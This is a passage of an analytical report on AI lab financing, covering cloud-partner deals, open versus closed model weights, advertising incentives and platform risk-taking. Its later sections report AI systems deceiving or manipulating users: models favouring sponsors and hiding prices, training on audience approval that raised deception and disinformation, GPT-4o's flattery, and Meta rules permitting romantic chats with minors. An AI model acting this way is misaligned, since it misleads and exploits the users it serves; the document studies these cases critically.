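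Google and Amazon can also influence Anthropic because they rent it computers and sell its Claude models to their cloud customers for a fee. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns investors that these companies, which all sell competing AI products, can see its prices and contract terms on their platforms and may put their own computing needs first.

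Cloud sales also complicate comparisons between Anthropic's revenue and OpenAI's. Anthropic counts cloud partners' sales as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of sales through some partners, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, and the second records $80 of revenue, so profit is the same.

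However, the difference can't explain Anthropic's lead. If 44% of its third-quarter revenue came through cloud companies, that share would be about $7.5 billion. The cloud companies would have had to keep more than 90% of it to bring Anthropic's revenue down to OpenAI's $10 billion.

### One dollar, there and back

Critics call these deals circular because some of the money an investor gives a lab comes back as payment for computing. Suppose a cloud company buys $1 of new shares in a lab, the lab spends the dollar renting the company's computers, and the company earns the 36% margin that Google Cloud reported in the third quarter of 2026.

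| Step | Cloud company's accounts | Lab's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company buys shares | $1 less cash and $1 more in investments, with no expense | $1 more cash and $1 more equity, with no revenue |
| The lab pays for computing | $1 of revenue, 64 cents of costs and 36 cents of operating profit | $1 of costs |
| Other investors later pay twice as much for the lab's shares | A $1 gain in net profit, but none in operating profit | No gain or loss on ordinary shares |

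If the cloud company owned the whole lab, it would be selling to itself and couldn't count the sales as revenue. It would report only the 64 cents of costs. Financing an outside lab turns that 64-cent operating loss into a 36-cent operating profit for supplying the same computing.

If the lab fails and its shares become worthless, the cloud company still has to write off its $1 investment. After the earlier 36-cent profit, its total loss is 64 cents. But the write-off appears years later, and outside operating profit.

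The round trip also raises the platform's free cash flow. The lab's payment counts as cash from operations, but the platform's purchase of the lab's shares isn't deducted because it isn't capital expenditure. At Alphabet, for example, some of the cash that Google Cloud appears to bring in could have started as Alphabet's own investment in a lab.

Google's $33 billion investment equals about 27% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Google, and Amazon's investment equals about 16% of Anthropic's contract with Amazon, so the circular part of the funding is smaller than critics sometimes suggest. Anthropic has to raise the rest from customers and other investors. It owes Google the promised amount even if it buys less computing. Dina quotes the filing as saying, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

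The third row of the table has mattered more to reported profits so far. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's stakes in private companies added $62.9 billion to its profits between January and September 2026, and that Anthropic accounted for most of that. Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. A rise in Anthropic's value can therefore increase its owners' profits and, through the notes, add to Anthropic's own losses.

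### Microsoft, OpenAI and the contract terms

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The $122 billion round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Microsoft's stake would fall to about 23% once all of it was paid if Microsoft bought no shares in the round.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show that a lab can pay a cloud company far more than the company pays it. According to 赵, OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion, of which $10.6 billion was for research and development, probably mostly training. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion, so it couldn't have paid Microsoft from sales alone. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019, less than OpenAI paid it in 2025. Much of what OpenAI paid must therefore have come from customers and other investors,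 though it covered some of the bill with computing credits.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which examined the contracts behind Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity and some rights to share in revenue, and the labs had to spend a large portion of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

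Some contracts gave the cloud companies more than shares. To varying degrees, the companies also got rights to be consulted on decisions, exclusive arrangements, and access to confidential technical and business information, while the labs got discounted computing. The staff worried that such terms could make it hard for a lab to change suppliers and for other start-ups to get chips and skilled engineers, but they did not conclude that any of the deals broke the law.

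The labs have since become less dependent on a single supplier. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the commission's chair, still sees "the deep kind of conflicts" in the cloud companies' stakes.

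The chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also joined Google and Microsoft in the $26 billion private sale alongside Anthropic's listing. Anthropic's spending on computing supports demand for the chips these suppliers design or make. The whole sale would cover only about 3% of Anthropic's commitments.

### China's independent labs

Alibaba and Tencent have invested in outside labs while building their own. Alibaba spent about $800 million on roughly 36% of Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, in its financial year to March 2024, and Tencent later bought a smaller stake. According to press reports, Alibaba paid partly in credits for its cloud. A cloud company that pays in credits hands over no cash for that part of its stake. It receives shares, owes the lab computing time and records revenue as the lab uses it.

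Two other start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in both. Each listing raised between $500 million and $650 million, less than 1% of the $93.5 billion that investors paid for shares in Anthropic's listing. Before it listed, Zhipu's accounts resembled OpenAI's on a much smaller scale. In the first half of 2025, it had revenue of 191 million yuan and a loss of about 2.4 billion yuan.

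The sums would be minor expenses for Alibaba or Tencent. Tencent's new AI products reduced its operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in a single quarter. A stake in a start-up is a cheap way for a platform to benefit if its own lab falls behind. The start-up gets computing power and money, but from a company that also wants to win its customers.

### DeepSeek and SpaceX

DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, began without a platform. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that uses computer models to trade shares. The fund already owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which it had bought before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. DeepSeek took no outside investment in its first two years.

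This is a cross-subsidy in the ordinary sense, although the profits came from trading. Such profits can vary enormously. A hypothetical fund might manage $10 billion and charge clients 1% a year plus a fifth of any gains. It would earn $1.1 billion in fees in a year when its investments rose 50%, but $100 million in a year when they didn't rise.

DeepSeek could rely on such a patron partly because its models were cheap to train. It estimated that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. That figure assumes rented chips and leaves out earlier experiments and salaries, so the lab as a whole cost much more. A successful hedge fund could still afford it, but no hedge fund's fees would cover OpenAI's $45 billion.

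SpaceX launches rockets and sells internet access through its Starlink satellites. In February 2026 it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had already taken over the social network X. SpaceX then raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI now has a parent with other businesses, as Google's lab does, but most of SpaceX's other businesses have nothing to do with AI or advertising.

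SpaceX also earns money from a rival lab, Anthropic, which pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing in its Colossus data centres under a contract described in InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. The contract runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Starlink subscribers, advertisers on X, shareholders and Anthropic's customers therefore help to pay for Musk's models. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose this income but could use the chips for its own lab.

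Alphabet also owns shares in SpaceX. Money from Google could go to Anthropic, then to SpaceX as rent, and benefit Google as a shareholder in both companies, even though Google's own lab competes with them.

### How sharp the division still is

In late 2026, platform-funded and venture-funded labs differ more in who controls them than in where their money comes from. Platforms own large parts of Anthropic and OpenAI, supply their computers and handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales. The platforms are themselves selling shares and borrowing to build data centres, some of which they rent to these labs.

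Available cash no longer clearly separates independent labs from platform companies either. Anthropic's operations paid for its small capital budget in the first half of 2026, while four platform companies ran short of cash in the third quarter. The comparison favors Anthropic because the owners of the facilities it rents pay for construction, but it still shows that independent labs aren't always the ones short of money. OpenAI still struggles for money and depends on investors far more than Anthropic does.

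Labs with and without a platform differ more clearly in who controls them. Google can give Gemini another billion dollars of chips tomorrow, or move its researchers to Search. It can do neither at Anthropic, where it has no vote and has to negotiate a contract. But Anthropic also has no parent company that must rescue it. If Anthropic's revenue collapsed, Google would lose a cloud customer and much of the value of its stake. That might be reason enough to help, but Google could also accept the loss and let Gemini take Anthropic's customers.

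## How the paying business shapes what a lab builds and gives away

A lab that sells access to its models can't give the same models away without losing sales. A platform company can earn money from a free model by renting out the computers that run it, or from a free assistant by showing adverts and arranging purchases. The company's main business may therefore influence which models its lab publishes, what its assistants are for and perhaps what they recommend.

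### Why give away an expensive model?

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and adapt it. If a company keeps the weights closed, others can use the model only through the company's apps or its API, a paid service that lets their software send requests to the model.

Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that technology companies try to make the complements of their own products as cheap as possible. For example, IBM, which sold consulting, paid programmers to work on free software because clients who used it would need consultants.

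A cloud company can reason about AI in the same way. Write D for the extra computing that customers would rent, from any cloud company, if the model were free. Write s for the share of that business the company would win, m for its profit margin and A for the profit it could make by keeping the model closed and selling access. Publishing the weights pays if

- s × D × m > A

Suppose the extra business, D, is $10 billion a year, the margin is 20% and selling access would earn a profit of $0.5 billion. The company then has to win more than 25% of the extra business to make more from publishing the model than from selling access. That isn't guaranteed, because any cloud company can host an open model. If the profit from access grows to $1 billion, the threshold rises to 50%. A lab can therefore have good reason to publish its models while few people pay for them and to stop once more people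 do.

Giving away a model was a relatively easy decision for Meta when it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing Llama wouldn't hurt Meta's revenue the way it would a closed lab's. He expected outside developers to improve the tools around Llama, much as other companies had made Meta's servers cheaper by adopting its published designs. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's model the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

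These benefits are all indirect. A Llama model on someone else's computer shows no Meta adverts and sends Meta no data, so Meta gains only if openness makes its own AI better or cheaper, or weakens rivals that depend on API sales. Meta also didn't offer Llama to everyone on equal terms, since companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission to use it.

### Alibaba's cloud and the open Qwen models

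Alibaba releases open Qwen models and can charge directly for the cloud computing that developers use with them. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) quotes the chairman as saying that the company makes money because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure". By then, users had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times and built over 200,000 models from them. According to AI Central, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products.

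The evidence that downloads led to cloud sales is weak. The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported that Alibaba earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by renting out chips. A person familiar with its strategy told the paper that open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". But KrASIA attributes most of the cloud's AI revenue to Alibaba's proprietary models, much of it earned through APIs. Perhaps the two reports define AI revenue differently. Neither gives much support to Tsai's argument, because customers can run anyone's model on a rented chip, and API customers pay for access rather than download the model.

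Alibaba's own managers seem to have had doubts. Caixin Global (2026) reports that they had expected profits to follow as developers used more AI, but when demand for AI agents took off, Qwen 3.5 was behind start-ups' models at programming. According to the Financial Times, senior managers had pressed Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, a prominent supporter of open release, about the cost of training models to give away. Lin resigned in March 2026. Wu told staff in an email about the departure that Alibaba would stick to its open-source strategy, according to the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026). About four weeks later, Alibaba released three closed models in three days. *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* (Ding, 2026) linked the releases partly to weakness in the company's e-commerce business.

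### How open Meta and Alibaba still are

| Month in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Meta's Muse Spark | Closed |
| April | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| August | Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Open, with conditions for large businesses |
| August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, a small model | Open |
| October | Meta's Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October | Meta's Muse Spark Open | Open, with conditions for large businesses |
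| November | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Closed |

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba had kept its top models closed since late 2025. Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, but its licence protected Alibaba's cloud business. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a company that earns more than $50 million a year from hosting the model or from a coding assistant built on it needs a separate agreement with Alibaba. This raises s in the formula, because rival clouds have to stay under that limit or negotiate.

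Alibaba returned to closed weights with Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that outside developers pay $1.50 per million tokens (fragments of text) they send to the model and $4.50 per million it produces. Those prices are 25% lower than the $2 and $6 that *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) gave for overseas users of the model's open predecessor. Alibaba hasn't used the closed weights to raise its prices, probably because competition prevents it. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its 'open' AI model* describes a price war in which DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent.

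Meta opens some models but keeps its best ones closed. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Meta made Muse Glimmer by training a small model on the output of the larger, closed Muse Spark. Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. By the time Muse Spark Open appeared in October, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, and it wouldn't say whether it would open either. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training. He ranks it as the strongest American open model by some distance, but behind the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

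A company that earns more than $20 million a month across all its activities needs a separate licence to use Muse Spark Open in a product. Companies other than Meta get most of the income from hosting the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists Together AI and Baseten among the hosts, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon among those distributing the weights.

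Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta sells Muse Wonder through an API and a coding subscription. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer quite fits the company, because it now has sales to lose. As the formula predicts, Meta gives away an older model and charges for the new one. This doesn't prove that revenue was the reason, since a company worried about misuse or about helping its competitors might make the same choice.

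Having a platform business does not fully explain why a lab gives models away. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published some of the strongest open models, although neither has a large advertising or cloud business. Google has both, but it keeps Gemini closed and publishes the smaller Gemma models. Even OpenAI released two open models in August 2025.

Whether a lab publishes its models probably depends more on its position in the race than on its parent company. A challenger with few paying customers has less to lose by publishing than a leader does, and it can win developers quickly. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open models partly to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A rich parent mainly makes it easier to keep publishing without direct income. Moonshot can require up to 30% of revenue from partners with annual sales above $20 million,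 according to The Next Web, which also reports that Alibaba was planning similar terms for its biggest users. If Alibaba, which sells cloud services, also wants a share of revenue, cloud sales alone may not justify giving away a frontier model.

### Free assistants and the value of attention

Adverts change what a lab gains when somebody asks a chatbot one more question:

- gain from one more question = income from adverts and purchases − cost of answering

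On a flat subscription, an extra question uses computing time and brings in no revenue, though the lab still wants the customer to renew. Suppose instead an answer costs 0.2 cents to produce and one answer in twenty carries an advert worth 10 cents. Each answer then brings in an average of 0.5 cents, so the lab gains an average of 0.3 cents from every extra answer, even if the user already has what they need.

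A company can also use conversations with an AI assistant to target adverts shown outside the chat. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's exchanges with its assistant to choose the posts and adverts they see on its apps. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see adverts for hiking boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to target adverts. The change took effect on December 16, 2025, except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users elsewhere could opt out only by not using the assistant.

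Meta can therefore profit from an assistant that has no adverts of its own, and could profit more if the assistant knows its users better. Fried reports that Meta promoted Muse Wonder partly on its "Active Memory", which keeps important information about a user from one conversation to the next. Memory makes any assistant more useful, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer it too, so the feature by itself isn't a sign of advertising motives.

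Zuckerberg has also made a promise that would limit this use of data. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he says people will be able to trust a personal agent with everything because nobody else will have access to their information, and he compares this to encryption on WhatsApp. If Meta builds agents that way, it can't read the conversations to target adverts and will need other income. The essay proposes free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more computing. Meta made $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, but the word "advertising" doesn't appear in the 6,542-word essay, as PPC Land points out.

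Google puts adverts in AI search but has been more careful with its chatbot. In October 2024 it began showing them in the United States in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, and in 2025 it started testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search. Google said searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as ordinary ones. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for adverts in the Gemini app. Google can wait because people who want to buy things still use its search engine.

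At Alibaba and Tencent, the assistant leads users to the company's other services. Alibaba's Qwen app covers more than 20 kinds of service, including shopping and travel, according to Rao, and 250 million people have tried AI shopping for the first time through it. Alibaba also has an AI tool that uses merchants' data from Taobao and Tmall to help run their shops, though some merchants have complained that Alibaba's earlier AI tools distorted images or cost extra. Tencent's Xiaowei would similarly lead users to WeChat's shops.

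An independent assistant could look for the best price anywhere, but Alibaba earns more if the customer buys on Taobao. Usage figures can't show whether Qwen steers people towards more expensive products. Platforms do defend their hold on customers, however. In December 2025 ByteDance put its Doubao assistant on a phone where it could operate other companies' apps. Some users were soon logged out of WeChat, and ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat.

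### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The clearest evidence of what a platform was willing to let its chatbots do is *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that Reuters reported on in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which set out what employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots.

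The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false information about a public figure if it added that the information was untrue. According to the document, acceptable answers weren't necessarily ideal.

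Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls.

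A related Reuters story included some evidence of motive. Former employees said Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Alison Lee, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, said the best way to sustain use was to prey on people's desire to be seen and validated. But this is only circumstantial evidence of advertising's role. Character.AI, a start-up funded by subscriptions and venture capital, also let teenagers form intense attachments to chatbots, and families have sued it over the results.

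OpenAI had a milder version of the problem before it sold any adverts. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training a model to please people can damage it however the lab is funded.

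### What happens when models have something to sell

Experiments can separate the effect of commercial incentives from other differences between companies. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed models to favour a sponsor, then had them answer users whose interests differed from the sponsor's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of trials. When users were already trying to buy something else, GPT 5.1 brought up a sponsored option in 94% of trials. Qwen 3 Next hid unfavourable prices in 24%.

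*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the study's four experiments on twelve models and came within four percentage points of its main result for GPT-3.5. It also identified three setup mistakes that the original description didn't rule out, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Users could remove the bias on every model by adding a request of about thirty tokens. This didn't solve the problem when the sponsored product was harmful, and few people will think to add the request if they don't know the assistant has a sponsor.

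These models were following instructions that a company could simply decide not to give. Training on audience reactions is harder to control. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played the audience and chose between them, and the researchers trained the two models on its choices and comments.

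| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so most posts could still have been accurate even after disinformation nearly tripled. Real audiences might also punish lies that a simulated one overlooks. The experiment does show that models can become more dishonest without anyone asking them to, which makes it more relevant to a company that trains on engagement than to one that only places a labelled advert under an answer.

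Labels have limits too. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that a sponsor could influence which topics or considerations an answer emphasises without mentioning a product, leaving no particular passage to mark as sponsored. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Tohidi and colleagues in which AI-written articles changed people's views on policy through selective emphasis alone, while being equally accurate. None of this shows that Meta or Google has altered its assistant's answers for advertisers, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if either did, because they don't know what the answers would otherwise have been.

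### OpenAI sells adverts and Anthropic refuses

OpenAI has also moved into advertising, although no consumer platform owns it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he found combining adverts with AI "uniquely unsettling" and saw adverts as a last resort. But OpenAI had hundreds of millions of non-paying users to serve, and in February 2026 it began testing adverts in the United States for adults using ChatGPT's free version or its cheapest subscription.

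OpenAI said it would label adverts, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what the answers say. It also said it wouldn't sell conversations to advertisers, and it ruled out adverts near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. But it chooses adverts partly by the topic of the conversation, so it now has some of the same interest in users' questions as Google and Meta, even though it had no older advertising business.

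Anthropic took the opposite position that month. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promised that its Claude assistant would carry no adverts and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. It argued that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without adverts can explore the causes, while one with adverts has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also ran television commercials mocking adverts in AI. Altman called the commercials dishonest and argued that adverts let OpenAI serve people who can't pay.

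Both companies' positions suit their customers. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up relatively little by refusing adverts. A lab with a huge free audience would give up much more revenue by making the same promise, whether or not it belongs to a platform. Anthropic also left itself room to change its mind if it explained why.

Marketing can still influence a model's answers when the lab refuses adverts. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested product descriptions written to appeal to AI models. Claims of authority, including made-up clinical evidence, were worth about 0.17 rating points, and products that made them reliably beat the established brand in direct comparisons. Once competitors used such language, brands that didn't use it received no recommendations.

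## Whether platform money makes a lab take more risk

Platform money probably made Google slower to release chatbots before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, labs with and without a platform have rushed releases in similar ways, and competition explains their timing better than funding does.

In this section, risk means the chance that a release harms people outside the company. It does not include purely financial risks, such as an expensive training run failing, which mostly hurt whoever funded the work.

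### Why a rich company might be more careful

Some of the best-known evidence comes from American banks. The government insured their deposits for a fixed fee, so a bank could make riskier loans without paying more for the insurance. For decades most banks didn't take much advantage of this. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether they held back because a bank that failed would lose its charter, or licence to operate, which was valuable while banks faced little competition. Keeley found that as competition made charters less valuable, banks took on riskier assets and held less capital. Later studies of charter value and risk gave mixed results.

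Google's search profits are its equivalent of a valuable charter. If its chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, people might trust its search engine less, while a start-up has no such business to damage. This gives Google a reason to be careful even if no court makes it pay damages, but only about harm that customers would notice and blame on Google.

A rich company can also pay for more of the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company treats a liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. In one of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even if society would be better off without it, and then spend too little on running it safely.

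Take a model release that could cause $100 billion of harm. Extra testing would cost $0.5 billion and cut the probability of that harm from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $1 billion of harm on average, so it's worth doing, but not every company would do it:

| | Company with $20 billion in assets | Company that can pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment without the testing | 2% × 20 = $0.4 billion | 2% × 100 = $2.0 billion |
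| Average payment with the testing | 1% × 20 = $0.2 billion | 1% × 100 = $1.0 billion |
| Gain from the testing | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Cost of the testing | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Decision | Declines | Accepts |

The testing pays for itself only if the company has more than $50 billion to lose.

This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It also assumes that victims can prove the company caused the harm, that courts award damages for all of it, and that the company has no insurance and cares only about the average result.

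Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it didn't take reasonable care. If a court would count the extra testing as reasonable care, testing cuts the company's chance of paying from 2% to zero, rather than to 1%, and the threshold falls to $25 billion. A company with $30 billion would skip the testing under strict liability but do it under negligence. The company with $20 billion would still skip it. Shavell concluded more generally that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care, but less so under negligence than under strict liability.

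Insurance may not fix the problem. A company with few assets has less reason to buy it, because part of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on victims. If the company does buy insurance, it may become less careful unless the insurer can check its precautions. An insurer can easily confirm that a factory has sprinklers, but it would be much harder to judge whether a lab has tested a model properly.

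Even a rich parent company may not have to pay for all the harm its lab causes. It can put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, and some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for. If a release could cause $10 trillion of harm, a company able to pay $500 billion would have a financial reason to weigh only 5% of it.

The leading venture-funded labs are also no longer poor. Anthropic had roughly $240 billion in cash and short-term investments after its listing, more than twice the cost of the harm in the example. It has promised much of that money to cloud companies, so victims might have to compete with those companies for it. Still, the difference between Anthropic and Google under Shavell's argument is now much smaller than it would have been in 2022.

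### Why a rich parent might encourage risk

The opposite prediction comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied state-owned firms in socialist economies. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, argued that the more a firm expects someone else to cover its losses, the softer its budget constraint is and the less it responds to prices. The idea applies beyond socialism. Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, disagrees with economists who confine it to state rescues of socialist firms.

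For example, a lab might consider a launch with an even chance of gaining $2 billion or losing $3 billion, which is an average loss of $0.5 billion. If the lab's managers expect headquarters to absorb $2 billion of any loss, they will see the launch as an average gain of $0.5 billion. Headquarters would lose $1 billion on average, so it should stop the launch if it understands the odds.

This argument is weaker at a platform company, where the executives who cover the loss often also approve the launch. A soft budget can also make a lab more careful, because the lab doesn't need next month's revenue to survive and can test for longer. Kornai's theory predicts waste more clearly than it predicts danger to the public.

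The other reason for a platform to take risks is fear. If a rival's AI could replace search or social media, waiting may cost more than a bad launch. The effect can be written as a simple comparison, where V is the value of the core business, q is the amount by which more testing lowers the chance of a scandal, s is the share of V a scandal would destroy, and t is the share of V that rivals would take during the delay. Waiting pays if

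- q × s × V > t × V

Suppose V is $1 trillion, three more months of testing would cut the chance of a scandal from 10% to 5%, and a scandal would destroy 4% of V. The extra testing is then worth 0.05 × 0.04 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. If no rival has a popular product, the delay might cost 0.05% of V, or $0.5 billion, and the company waits. If a rival is growing quickly and the delay would cost 1% of V, or $10 billion, the company launches.

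The value of the core business, V, appears on both sides and cancels out, so a company whose core business was worth a tenth as much would make the same two decisions. Having more to lose makes a company cautious only while a scandal is the main threat to its business, and gives it a reason to hurry once a rival becomes the bigger threat.

### Whether outside investors encourage or restrain risk

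If a venture-funded lab needs a strong new model to raise its next round, a few months of extra testing could reduce its valuation or use up most of its remaining cash. This is a real concern for OpenAI, which by its own forecast will need more money by late 2027.

Defenders of outside finance reply that investors discipline labs, because they can refuse to fund a badly run one. Investors also have a reason to care about safety, because a serious accident could make their shares worthless.

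But shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares, which is the problem Shavell described. An investor might put $1 billion into a lab whose next launch is equally likely to triple the investment or to destroy the company and cause $100 billion of harm. The investor's stake would be worth $1.5 billion on average after the launch, while almost all of the harm would fall on other people.

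OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed that investors can influence a lab without controlling its board. The board dismissed Sam Altman and said he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, as did almost all of OpenAI's staff, and he was back within five days. The board didn't cite safety as its reason, so the episode is better evidence of investors' power than of their attitude to risk.

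### LaMDA and the years before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot long before ChatGPT. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google had let only small groups outside the company try LaMDA, with tight limits on what they could do.

Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had wanted to release a chatbot to the public. They left in 2021 and founded the chatbot start-up Character.AI, where they made very different releases with venture money than they could at Google. The comparison is suggestive but biased, because engineers who were unusually keen to release chatbots had more reason to leave.

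Google's executives gave a reason for their caution that fits the franchise-value theory well. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Entrepreneur reports that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". According to Gizmodo, he and Sundar Pichai were concerned that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products. The newsletter hi, tech quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Google and Meta both had "a lot to lose" from systems that invent things.

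Executives have an obvious reason to describe a missed opportunity as prudence. Three years later, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. But he also said that Google had underinvested in AI and hadn't taken it seriously enough, so caution was only part of the explanation.

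Google may also have been protecting its revenue more than its users, because a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves fewer links to sell adverts beside. Franchise value also explains this kind of caution, but any benefit to the public is accidental.

Other labs fit the theory less well. Meta had a huge business to protect, yet two weeks before ChatGPT it released a public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing. It withdrew the demo after three days because the model produced convincing but false scientific text. Anthropic had no older business to protect, but it had trained an early version of Claude by spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The most likely reason is its leaders' beliefs, since several of its founders had left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety.

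The prediction of caution therefore fits Google before ChatGPT, but funding wasn't the only thing that could make a lab hold back.

### How Google came to hurry Bard

ChatGPT became a popular rival to Google within weeks. Creative Collaboration's *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* (2023) describes a New York Times report that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had held emergency meetings with executives. Google believed ChatGPT could threaten its $149 billion search business. The company created a fast-track review for AI products called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

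In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google released Bard, a chatbot built on a version of LaMDA. Some employees who tested it before release were alarmed. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based partly on interviews with 18 current and former workers, reports that one employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice could kill someone.

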